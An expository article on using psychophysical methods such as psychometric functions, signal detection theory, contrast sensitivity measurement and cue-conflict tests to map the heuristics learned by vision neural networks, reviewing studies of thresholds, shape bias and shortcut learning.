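# Using psychophysical methods to map the heuristics learned by neural networks

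## How psychophysics measures an observer and what counts as a learned heuristic

Psychophysics is the branch of experimental psychology that measures how a person's responses depend on the physical properties of what they see, hear or feel. Gustav Fechner, a German physicist and philosopher, named the field and worked out its first methods in 1860. Typical questions are how faint a light can get before people stop noticing it, or how much two weights must differ before people can tell them apart.

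More recently, researchers have begun running the same kind of experiment on artificial neural networks, programs that learn a task by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights on examples. Nobody writes down the rule a network ends up following, and the weights are hard to interpret. Psychophysics doesn't need the weights, because it uses only inputs and responses. Psychophysicists call whoever or whatever gives the responses the observer. Hexley, Morimoto and Spitschan (2023), in *Psychophysics*, write mainly about human observers but allow that a computational algorithm can be one too.

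Most of the networks in these experiments work on images. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes small learned filters over an image in many layers, so that early layers respond to small patches and later ones to larger regions. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and lets information pass between any two of them from the first layer on. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and, in most of these experiments, answers in text.

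### The psychometric function

A psychophysical experiment changes one measurable property of a stimulus in steps, holds everything else fixed, and counts responses. To measure contrast vision, for example, an experimenter shows a patch of grey stripes many times at each of several contrasts and records how often the observer detects it. If the high-contrast stripes were also wider, the experimenter could not tell which property affected detection. Laboratories that test humans use calibrated monitors, darkened rooms and chin rests to control what the observer sees. An experimenter who tests a network can set every pixel exactly and needs none of that equipment, but changing one property of an image can still change another. Blurring a photograph to remove surface texture, for instance, also softens outlines.

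The curve that relates stimulus strength to the probability of a given response is the psychometric function. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, give its usual form:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β)

Here x is the strength of the stimulus and ψ(x) the probability of a correct response (or of a "yes"). F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A common choice is the Weibull function, F = 1 − exp[−(x/α)^β], in which α shifts the curve along the axis and β mostly controls its steepness. The other two parameters set the floor and the ceiling:

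- γ is the guess rate, the performance that remains when the stimulus is too weak to help. In a forced-choice task, where the observer must pick one of n alternatives, it is about 1/n.
- λ is the lapse rate, the share of errors that remains however strong the stimulus gets. People blink, or press the wrong key.

The threshold is the stimulus strength at which performance reaches a fixed criterion. The criterion is set by convention, often at 50% for yes/no answers and halfway between floor and ceiling for forced choice. The slope is the rate at which performance changes around the threshold. In *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures*, Treutwein (1995) describes a real case in which people had to find the one stimulus out of nine that contained a brief interruption. Guessing should give 11.1% correct, and the data gave 9.4%. The lapse rate was 2.4%, and the threshold was at 55.5% correct, halfway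 between chance and perfect performance.

A single lapse can badly distort an estimated slope. Wichmann and Hill describe an observer who completes six blocks of 50 trials but blinks on the last trial, at the easiest level, and guesses wrong. Performance in that block drops from 100% to 98%. If the analyst has fixed the lapse rate λ at zero, the fitted slope falls from 1.045 to 0.560, because the curve can accommodate an error at an easy level only by becoming shallower everywhere. If λ is free to vary, the slope barely changes (1.062).

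These parameters also apply to networks, but their meaning changes. A person shown the same faint stripes twice may detect them only once because the nervous system is noisy, and this noise makes the human curve S-shaped instead of a single step. A CNN or ViT normally gives the same answer to the same image every time. Its curve is smooth only because the experimenter averages over many images, and the network's answer switches from right to wrong at a different stimulus level for each one. A shallow slope in a network therefore means that the images vary widely in difficulty, and its "lapses" are images it gets wrong even when they are undegraded.

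The whole curve is worth having, because an average can hide most of what matters. Take two invented networks on a task with five possible answers, tested at five levels of added noise (performance falls from left to right, since noise weakens the signal):

| Noise level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 95% | 95% | 90% | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| Network B | 80% | 75% | 70% | 65% | 60% | 70% |

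A and B both average 70% accuracy. A is nearly perfect up to noise level 3, then loses 40 points in one step and ends at 20%, which is chance level. B misclassifies a fifth of the images at the lowest noise level and then loses only five points per step.

Even which network tolerates more noise depends on the accuracy threshold. With linear interpolation between the measured points, A stays at or above 75% correct up to about level 3.4, and B only up to level 2. If the threshold is 60%, A reaches level 3.75 and B reaches level 5. The better network for a user depends on how noisy the images will be. If 90% of them are at level 1 and 10% at level 5, A gets 87.5% right and B gets 78%. If they are split evenly between those two levels, A gets 57.5% right and B gets 70%.

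### Choosing the trials

In the method of constant stimuli, which goes back to Fechner, the experimenter fixes the stimulus levels in advance and presents them in random order. The method is reliable but slow, because many trials use levels at which the observer always or never succeeds. Adaptive methods use the responses so far to choose the next level. In the simplest, the staircase, the stimulus gets weaker after each correct response and stronger after each mistake, until the direction has reversed a set number of times, such as twelve. The average level at the last four reversals then serves as the threshold.

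The best stimuli to test depend on which parameters the experimenter wants to estimate. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to choose the trials in a psychophysical experiment. When the goal was to estimate threshold and slope, the network chose stimuli near the estimated threshold. When the goal was to estimate guess and lapse rates, it chose stimuli at the extremes, where a mistake on an easy stimulus suggests a lapse rather than a lack of ability. QUEST+, an established adaptive method that targets all four parameters at once, estimated guess and lapse rates less well because threshold and slope dominated its choice of trials. The latest methods, such as the one in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), can also use data from earlier participants.

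Saving trials usually matters less with networks, because they do not tire and a few thousand extra trials often take little compute. Researchers can therefore test fixed levels over the full range, and generally should. A staircase that converges on one threshold would miss most of the difference between networks A and B.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The simplest task is yes/no: is there a pattern in this image? Its weakness is that an observer who says "yes" to everything detects every pattern. Signal detection theory deals with this by splitting performance in two. It assumes that each trial produces some amount of internal evidence, which varies from trial to trial and is higher on average when the signal is present. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion. A "yes" to a signal is a hit and a "yes" to no signal is a false alarm. Sensitivity is the distance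 between the two distributions of evidence, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The criterion's position is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is zero when the observer favours neither answer and negative when the observer leans towards "yes".

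*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example of two people who must say whether they have seen certain faces before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones, scoring 84% correct overall. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but accepts 50% of the new ones, scoring 74%. Despite the different scores, their memory is equally good as measured by d′, which is 2 for both. They differ only in how readily they say "old".

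A shift in criterion can easily look like a shift in perception. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a finding that people have higher thresholds for swear words than for neutral words. The mind may shield itself from unpleasant words, or people may want to be sure before they report a swear word to a psychologist. Raw thresholds cannot distinguish these explanations. The sensitivity measure d′ can help, but it is independent of the criterion only if both distributions of evidence are normal and have the same standard deviation. Yes/no data alone cannot test either assumption.

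Forced choice prevents an observer's readiness to say "yes" from affecting the result. Instead of answering "yes" or "no", the observer has to say which of two images contains the pattern, and the experimenter randomises the order.

Response bias becomes a problem again with vision-language models, because the convenient way to test them is to ask what they see. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) fits a separate Weibull curve to a model's yes/no answers for each prompt and spatial frequency (how fine the detail in an image is), with ten presentations per condition. It defines the threshold as the contrast at which the model reports a pattern half the time. The fitted formula has no guess rate, so a prompt that makes the model say "yes" more freely would lower the threshold, just as greater contrast sensitivity would. Measuring how often the model says "yes"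 to blank images (its false-alarm rate) would distinguish the two.

Some experiments have no correct answers, so bias and sensitivity have to be separated using the response curve. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) uses pictures that blend a duck and a rabbit at five mixing levels and records how often people and vision models answer "rabbit". The difference between the mixing level at which the answers split evenly and the true midpoint measures bias. The slope of the curve at the even split measures sensitivity to the mixture.

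### Heuristics, shortcuts and distribution shift

An image of an object usually contains several cues, which are properties such as outline, texture or colour that each give some information about the right answer. A heuristic is a decision rule that uses only part of the relevant information and works on familiar inputs but can fail on others. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the narrower term "shortcut" for a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more demanding conditions. A shortcut performs well on these benchmarks because they leave out the conditions where it fails. A heuristic would be harmless if the information it ignores never affected the right answer.

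The gap exists because an ordinary test takes its items from the same source as the training data, so the test images share the regularities of the training images, whether those are there by design or by accident. Problems arise under a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it receives later. Inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

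In a simple example from their *shortcut perspective* code, Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement but failed on images that broke the link between position and category. It had learned to classify by location rather than shape. The ordinary test could not have revealed this, because both rules give the same answer on every image in it.

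Psychologists knew of this problem long before it appeared in neural networks. *Unintended cue learning* describes rats that seemed to have learned to tell colours apart, but the apparent ability disappeared when experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

### From an effect to a rule

Suppose that a network's accuracy drops when researchers weaken some cue. To get from there to the claim that the network follows a heuristic based on that cue takes four premises:

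1. The manipulation changed this cue and nothing else that the network could use.
2. The recorded answers reflect what the network computes from the image, and are not a product of the way the experimenter turned its output into an answer.
3. The proposed rule implies the observed pattern of responses, and rival rules imply a different pattern.
4. The network follows the same rule on ordinary images as on the experimental ones.

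The most stubborn difficulty is probably that different rules can explain the same performance. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained a CNN called ResNet-50 to detect whether an image contained a closed contour among distracting line fragments. On new images of the same kind, the network scored 99.95% and people scored 88%. The network's score is consistent with having learned what "closed" means, but also with having learned some other rule. People seem to judge closedness by following the line as a whole. The researchers then tested the network on 15 variants of the images without retraining it. Its accuracy stayed high with extra edges and, within limits, with curved contours, but fell almost to chance when they changed the line width or colour. People scored 91% when tested with white lines instead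 of black.

To find a candidate for the rule ResNet-50 was using, Funke and colleagues trained a second network, BagNet-33, which can only use patches of 33 by 33 pixels and therefore cannot follow a long contour. It still scored close to 90%. It relied largely on line ends on short edges. All the distracting fragments in the training images had long edges, so a short edge with a loose end indicated an open contour. This rule does not explain ResNet-50's performance, because when the distracting fragments had short edges too, BagNet-33 failed and ResNet-50 did well. The experiments counted against two candidate rules but did not identify the one ResNet-50 used. Funke and colleagues are cautious about rejecting even the first, since a system can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the concept.

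Accuracy near 100% is weak evidence about which rules an observer uses. *Methods and measurements to compare men against machines* therefore recommends harder tests, since finding that two observers' performance degrades in the same way as the images get worse is much better evidence that they use similar features. This is still not proof, because two rules can produce the same curve and fail on different images. Some researchers therefore also measure error consistency, which is how much more often two observers err on the same items than their accuracies alone would produce.

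A theory that predicts the curve's shape also helps, because fewer rival rules will match that shape by chance. The classic example is Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable difference is a constant fraction of the starting magnitude. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) proposes psychophysics as a general way to interpret networks, partly because it supplies such predictions. The paper combines behavioural tests with direct interventions on a model's internal activity.

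The readout, the method that turns a network's activity or output into an answer, can create an effect by itself. Suppose a network trained on individual breeds assigns 10% to each of five kinds of dog and 20% to one kind of cat, and the task is to choose between "dog" and "cat". Adding up the breeds for each animal gives "dog", but taking the single highest score gives "cat". Prompt wording can create effects in a VLM in the same way. An effect that disappears under another reasonable readout is poor evidence that the network learned a heuristic.

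It is easy to overlook the premise that a network weighs cues the same way on ordinary images as on experimental stimuli. These stimuli tend to be strange because they are designed to separate cues that normally go together. In a typical experiment, researchers put the texture of one object on the outline of another and compute shape bias, the fraction of answers that match the shape among those that match either the shape or the texture. Such an image is out-of-distribution, so the network might weigh the cues differently there than on photographs, and researchers have to check whether it does.

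Comparing networks with people also assumes that both took the same test. People have a lifetime of visual experience, while a network may have been trained only on images from one task. Experimenters often show people an image for a fraction of a second, but a network that maps pixels directly to an answer has no equivalent of viewing time. Funke and colleagues re-examined a reported difference between human and machine object recognition and found that it did not hold when they made the conditions more alike. Such mismatches can make a network seem to rely on an unusual rule when the test conditions explain the result.

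### What "predict" can mean

Whether such measurements predict a network's failures is really several questions, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

The easiest predictions are for untested levels of the same property. Someone who has measured network A at noise levels 1, 2, 3 and 5 can draw a curve through the points and come close to the 50% at level 4. Predictions beyond the measured range are unreliable. Someone who had only the results for levels 1 to 3 (95%, 95% and 90%) could not foresee the sharp drop at level 4.

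A more useful prediction would be how networks rank on a different shift, such as whether those that tolerate noise best also do best in fog or on scans from another hospital. Testing this takes many networks and an independent test set. The psychophysical measure also has to predict the ranking better than the networks' ordinary accuracy, a simpler measure that may rank them just as well. Robustness to one shift may not carry over to another. Funke and colleagues give the example of "stylised" training images, which are photographs repainted in other textures. Training on them improved networks' performance on the distortions that researchers first tried, and later on a range of common image corruptions. Yet Funke and colleagues think it unlikely to help against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to make a network err.

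The most demanding kind of prediction is of a particular failure in use, including the kind of input and preferably the wrong answer. Anyone who knows the star-and-moon network's location rule can predict that it will call a star at the top left a moon. Despite all the tests that Funke and colleagues ran on the closed-contour network, we can't yet make such predictions about it. We know it fails with a new line colour, but without knowing the rule behind that failure, we can only guess how it will respond to the next untested variant. Where a failure could hurt someone, we also need to predict how often the misleading cue will appear in use, which requires data from the place where the network will work.

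## Recognition and contrast thresholds of vision networks

RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016), in *PsyPhy*, applied almost the whole psychophysical method to object-recognition networks. They tested five CNNs (AlexNet, CaffeNet, GoogleNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19), all trained on ImageNet 2012, a set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. These networks are long out of date, and Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, note that newer models even beat people on some kinds of corrupted image. The design remains more useful than the results, because anyone measuring a network's threshold has to solve the same problems.

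### From a preferred view to a curve

An experiment on people usually starts from a view of the object that everyone recognises, so that later errors come from the manipulation. Nobody knows in advance which view that is for a network. RichardWebster and colleagues therefore searched for each network's "preferred view" of each category, the image with the highest score. The score is the probability that the network assigns to its top answer, made negative if that answer is wrong. For photographs, they searched the training images. For computer graphics, they rendered 40 three-dimensional object models at 100,000 random rotations and sizes each, and kept the highest-scoring view of each model.

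Starting from the preferred view, they changed one property in 200 steps, with the finest steps near the original image. They blurred photographs, covered parts of them, added black and white specks, or altered the brightness, contrast or sharpness. They could also turn or shrink the rendered objects. At each step they tested one image per category, and the share of correct answers gave one point on an item-response curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of change.

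This is effectively a psychometric function, but the researchers smoothed the points with a moving average over 15 levels instead of fitting a formula, so there are no estimates of slope or lapse rate. Newer work tends to fit a formula. The duck-rabbit study, *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, fits a logistic curve to the data from each of 19 simulated observers per network and checks how far the data depart from the curve.

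The researchers tested the networks on two tasks. In the matching task, they compared a degraded image with two intact ones, the original and an image from another category. The network was correct if, in its final feature layer, the degraded image's features correlated more strongly with the original's than with the other image's, and chance was 50%. In the classification task, the network had to pick the correct category out of 1,000.

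All five networks performed well at matching under rotation and under changes of contrast and sharpness. Other manipulations reduced accuracy to below 80%. When a rendered object shrank to 20% of its original size, accuracy fell to about 60% or lower, although a person can still see the object's structure clearly at that size. Classification was harder, and rotations that had caused only moderate losses in matching reduced some networks' accuracy to below 20%.

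Classification accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers raised the contrast, but stayed fairly stable when they lowered it, until the objects were very faint. A single accuracy figure would also have hidden this asymmetry. *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?* (2018) offers a partial explanation. In networks with more than one convolutional layer before the first pooling step, which condenses the features into a coarser grid, one early layer absorbed much of the change in contrast before it reached later layers.

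A camera in the dark records an image with lower contrast and more noise relative to the signal. RichardWebster and colleagues lowered the contrast of clean photographs without adding noise, so their results don't establish their conclusion that driving systems based on CNNs should work better in the dark than people with poor contrast vision do. The added noise could affect night driving more than the lower contrast does.

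Their explanation of why the five curves looked so alike is also weak. They suggest that training data shapes behaviour more than architecture does, but all five networks had the same training data, so the experiment could not compare the two.

Starting each curve from the network's preferred view also makes networks harder to compare. That view usually comes from an image in the network's own training set, and the photograph differs between networks, so a gap between two curves may partly reflect the photographs. The human comparison was limited. The 24 participants did five trials per manipulation at a single level, and in the classification task they chose from three options instead of 1,000. Network and human results were roughly consistent in two of eleven experiments.

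### Thresholds for recognising a face

A face-recognition system computes a similarity score for two images rather than assigning each image to one of a fixed list of categories. It reports a match if the score exceeds a set value, the match threshold. The choice of threshold affects every point on the item-response curve.

Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable*, chose the match threshold and the test faces together. For each candidate threshold, they listed every error the system made on unaltered images, either matching two different people or failing to match two images of the same person. They removed the person involved in the most errors and repeated this until no errors remained. An optimiser ran for 250 rounds to find the threshold that required the fewest removals, with a slight preference for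 higher thresholds, which produce fewer false matches. Each system therefore started with no errors, so any later errors came from the manipulation.

They tested five systems on 1,000 photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a benchmark on which the best systems already scored near the maximum. The manipulations included blur, occlusion, four kinds of noise, brightness, contrast and sharpness, again in 200 steps. They also rendered 206 artificial faces and changed their expressions in 50 steps.

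One of the changes tested was a blink. As the eyes closed, FaceNet, OpenFace and OpenBR stopped recognizing many of the faces, while VGG-Face and a small three-layer CNN still recognized all of them. OpenBR uses hand-designed features, yet it tolerated larger changes than several deep networks did in most of the experiments.

The comparison most relevant to prediction is between FaceNet and OpenFace, two reimplementations of the same Google algorithm. FaceNet had the higher published accuracy on LFW, 99.2% against 92.9%, but in most experiments it failed at milder distortions than the other systems did. After seeing the curves, Richard Webster and colleagues compared the code and data and found that FaceNet's training set left out difficult images, such as partly covered faces, which they think is the most likely cause. But the two systems also differed in architecture and face alignment,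 and nobody retrained either one to find out which difference was responsible.

The match rate, as the published algorithm defines it, is the share of altered faces that still match their own originals, so it does not count false matches between different people. A distortion that made all faces look alike would leave the match rate high while the system matched strangers to each other. For a phone lock or a police search, false matches could do more harm than missed ones, and measuring them would require a second curve.

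### The contrast sensitivity function

Contrast thresholds measure a more basic ability, detecting that a pattern is present. The usual stimulus is a grating, a set of stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly. A Gabor patch is a grating that fades out towards its edges. For each spatial frequency, the experimenter finds the lowest contrast at which the observer detects the pattern. Sensitivity is one divided by that threshold, so a threshold of 0.5% gives a sensitivity of 200. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) is the curve of sensitivity against spatial frequency.

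In people, the curve is an inverted U that peaks at about 2 to 4 cycles per degree of visual angle (a degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length). The eye's optics limit sensitivity to finer stripes, and inhibition between neighbouring nerve cells reduces sensitivity to broader ones. For coloured gratings, sensitivity is highest at low frequencies.

A network has no viewing distance, so the experimenter has to assume one to convert pixels into degrees of visual angle. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) assumes 60 pixels per degree, which makes a 224-pixel image 3.7 degrees wide and 4 cycles per degree equal to about 15 cycles per image. A different assumption would shift the whole curve along the frequency axis, so its shape is more informative than the position of its peak.

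An image classifier also has no output for "stripes present". Researchers get around this in two main ways.

One method is to train a readout. Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, froze the weights of 240 trained networks and trained a linear classifier on their features to pick which of two natural images had the higher contrast. They then tested it on pairs in which only one image contained a grating. Such a readout can be small. An example in the software documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of research software, has 512 inputs, two outputs and 1,026 trainable parameters.

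The resulting curves resembled human ones, with an inverted U for brightness and the highest sensitivity at low frequencies for colour. Networks trained on low-level tasks, such as removing noise from images, came closest, but human-like curves also appeared in networks trained to detect edges or recognise objects. Akbarinia and colleagues found human-like curves in every architecture they tested, in early layers of some networks and late layers of others.

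The other way is to measure how much the pattern changes the network's features, with no further training. *Human perception in computer vision* (2017) used an early version of this method, averaging the change in activity across a layer. In the output layer of one network, a grating at full contrast and frequency 75 caused about as much change as a grating at 18% contrast and frequency 12, so the network responded much less to the finer stripes.

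Cai and colleagues used the angle between two feature vectors, one for the image with the pattern (F₁) and one for the image without it (F₂):

S = (1/π) arccos[F₁ · F₂ / (‖F₁‖ ‖F₂‖)]

S is zero when the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. If a network's features followed human visibility, S would depend only on how far a pattern was above or below the human threshold, whatever its spatial frequency. The researchers took the human thresholds from *castleCSF*, a model of human contrast sensitivity (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024). They tested contrasts from half to double the threshold at 20 frequencies, then computed the rank correlation between S and contrast, expressed as a multiple of the threshold. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

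No network's contrast sensitivity curve followed the human one. The networks matched people better on masking tests, which measure how much contrast a pattern needs to be visible against another pattern. DINOv2, a family of models that learn from images without labels, came closest to people overall.

### Whose threshold is it?

The main objection to both methods is that the threshold may reflect the readout rather than the network. A network that computes precisely and without internal noise has no natural threshold, because even a faint grating changes its features slightly, and a good enough readout could in principle detect the change. The experimenter sets the threshold by choosing how the readout learns or how large a difference counts as detection.

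*A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns* (Reith and Wandell, 2019) reports how much the choice of classifier can affect measured sensitivity. Reith and Wandell added random noise to gratings, which made it possible to calculate the sensitivity of an ideal observer that uses all the available information. With the threshold set at d′ = 1.5, a CNN trained on the task was on average 2.9% less sensitive than the ideal observer, while a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, was 63% less sensitive. Both were given the same images, so the difference came entirely from the classifiers.

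A high threshold may therefore mean only that the readout is weak. A low threshold shows that the features contain information about the grating, but the network may not use that information to recognise objects. Results for gratings may also not generalise to other patterns. In the published version of their study, Reith and Wandell (2020) report that the CNN performed far worse than the ideal observer on certain complex textures.

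Akbarinia and colleagues used the same readout procedure on all 240 networks, so the differences between tasks and between layers probably come from the networks. The shape that the curves have in common could still come from the readout. Natural images have most of their contrast at low spatial frequencies, and a readout trained on them may be more sensitive to those frequencies whatever network it is attached to. Training the same readout on an untrained network or on raw pixels would test this.

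Cai and colleagues did compute the same scores from raw pixels, without a network, and also for ColorVideoVDP, an image-quality measure built to imitate human vision. The table gives these results and those for three of their 43 networks. OpenCLIP learned to match images with captions, and SAM learned to outline objects.

| | Detecting Gabor patches | Masking by a grating | Masking by noise | Contrast-matching error (lower is better) |
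| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pixels | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L/14 with registers) | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| OpenCLIP (ViT-L/14, LAION-2B) | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| SAM (ViT-H) | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.26 |

Only nine of the 43 networks scored higher than the raw pixels, used without any network, at detecting uncoloured Gabor patches. Only one beat the pixels on contrast matching, in which the observer adjusts one grating until its contrast seems equal to another's. However, all eight DINOv2 models beat the pixels on both masking tests, most by a wide margin. The measure is unlikely to explain that result, but the detection scores are harder to trust, since even ColorVideoVDP reaches only 0.55 on Gabor patches.

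Cai and colleagues also tried several distance measures and kept the angle because it fitted the human data best. This is a reasonable way to find out whether human-like sensitivity can be read from the features at all, but it biases the scores towards agreement with people.

A further control is to read out the same network's answers in two ways. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) did this in a task where 50 people and many networks had to name objects broken into fragments. The study took some of the networks' answers directly from their existing categories and others from a decoder fitted to new fragmented images.

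Different readouts can give different contrast sensitivity curves. Cai and colleagues found that OpenCLIP responded very unevenly across spatial frequencies. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* tested the related model CLIP by checking whether each image was closer to a phrase such as "an image with a pattern" or to "a flat image", and found high sensitivity and a much flatter curve. The models and stimuli were not identical, but the difference in results is a reason to distrust any contrast sensitivity function measured with a single readout.

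### Measurements on current models

The multimodal study's main experiment avoided a separate readout by asking eight open vision-language models whether they saw a pattern. The thresholds depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, as the weakness of yes/no answers would suggest. Some of this dependence may be legitimate, because the stimuli were patches of filtered noise and the 25 prompts included "Is there a noise on the image?" and "Is there a composition on the image?", which are different questions from whether there is a pattern.

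Averaged over prompts, the correlations between the models' curves and the human CSF ranged from 0.31 to 0.86. Both extremes came from Qwen2.5-VL models, and the smaller model had the higher correlation. None of the eight models matched human sensitivity in absolute terms, but the contrast levels were about 0.5 percentage points apart, which is too coarse to measure the lowest human thresholds well. Cai and colleagues had fed their networks unrounded pixel values because the rounding in ordinary 8-bit images is often larger than the faintest contrast people can detect.

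Researchers also still use trained readouts. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) trains them to detect a briefly flashed Gabor patch from the features of networks fitted to recordings from mouse visual cortex. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tests commercial vision-language models on the symbols used in eye charts and compares reasoning modes, prompts and means of access.

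Wolff and colleagues connect the human CSF to object recognition without a grating readout. People lose sensitivity to fine detail when they see an image only briefly, and their CSF then resembles the effect of a simple blur. Wolff and colleagues blurred images before giving them to an OpenCLIP model and compared its errors with those of people who saw the unblurred images for 200 milliseconds. The best blur raised error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37 and was close to the blur that best approximates the human CSF at that viewing time. Part of the apparent difference between the model and people therefore came from detail that the model could use and people could not.

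To test whether a network's own CSF predicts its failures, the multimodal study removed one band of spatial frequencies at a time from photographs, keeping the total distortion the same for each band. Two InternVL3 models lost the most accuracy at the frequencies where their measured sensitivity peaked, and adding noise band by band gave a similar result. Sensitivity measured with simple patterns therefore predicted failures on photographs, but the paper shows this for only two of its eight models, both from the same family and both with a clear peak to test.

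## Shape against texture in object recognition

A network that can detect both a cat's outline and its fur may use either to recognise the cat, and a network that used only the fur would often score as well as one that used the outline. Researchers have argued since 2018 over which cue image-recognition networks use, and the answer has changed with nearly every new experimental design.

### The cue-conflict experiment

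Most researchers used to assume that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. But CNNs could still classify images whose overall shape researchers had destroyed, as long as the texture survived, and they did badly on sketches. Their sensitivity to noise also suggested that they relied on texture. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), Robert Geirhos, then a graduate student at the University of Tübingen, explains that a little noise quickly distorts an image's local structure but leaves the object's shape more or less intact.

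Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested recognition with some cues removed. They turned 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock, into greyscale images, black silhouettes and edge drawings. They also collected 48 images of texture alone, such as elephant skin. People and four CNNs recognised almost all the photographs, greyscale versions and textures. The CNNs did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider on edge drawings. The CNNs may depend on texture, but they may also have failed because they had trained only on photographs, which look very different from drawings.

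The researchers therefore made images that contain both cues and look more like photographs. They used style transfer, which keeps the content of one image and gives it the surface statistics of another. One image showed a cat with the skin of an elephant, and a ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant with a probability of 64%. They made 1,280 of these images, 80 per category. All four networks had correctly classified every source image, so hard source images could not explain wrong answers.

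People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise meant to limit further visual processing, since a CNN processes an image in a single pass. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither cue and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The score is the shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Shape bias is N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture), where N_shape and N_texture are the numbers of answers that match the image's shape and its texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

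To test whether the training images caused networks to rely on texture, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph is given the style of a random painting. Texture then no longer indicates the category, but most of the overall shape survives. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five answers 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% of the time on the stylised version. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images reached 79% by the same measure. Its shape bias on the cue-conflict images was 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary ImageNet. A CNN can therefore learn to follow shape when texture in the training images doesn't indicate the category.

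The network trained only on stylised images classified 60.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs brought accuracy to 76.7% and raised the score on an object-detection benchmark from 70.7 to 75.1. Shape bias probably did not cause the improvement in detection, because the network trained on stylised images alone scored only 70.6. More varied training images could explain the gain just as well.

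### What the hybrid images contain

The experiment became the standard test of shape and texture use, and much of the later criticism concerns its images. For man-made objects, the "texture" was often a picture of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles, so it contained the object's shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that such textures carry colour and pieces of outline as well as texture. They also note that style transfer spreads the texture over both the object and the background, so the texture cue covers a larger area than the shape cue. This could favour texture in a CNN, which collects local evidence from the whole image. The silhouette icons that human participants clicked on may have pushed them towards shape.

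Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested how well style transfer separates shape from texture. They ranked categories by how easily networks recognised them from the shape in hybrid images, and compared this ranking with the rankings for silhouettes and edge drawings. If the hybrid images gave a clean shape cue, the ranking should agree with both. It agreed mainly with the edge-drawing ranking and hardly at all with the silhouette ranking. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with the measures of shape, which suggests that some shape leaks into the texture.

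They then asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the hybrid images. People got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. The human shape bias of 95.9% therefore reflects both a preference for shape and the difficulty of recognising many of the textures. The networks' preference for texture needs another explanation, since a texture that people can't identify may still be informative to a network.

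Kim and colleagues also criticise the score. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of the images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does a network that scores 80% and 20%, although the first can barely use either cue. Likewise, one network may have a higher shape bias than another only because it is worse at recognising texture.

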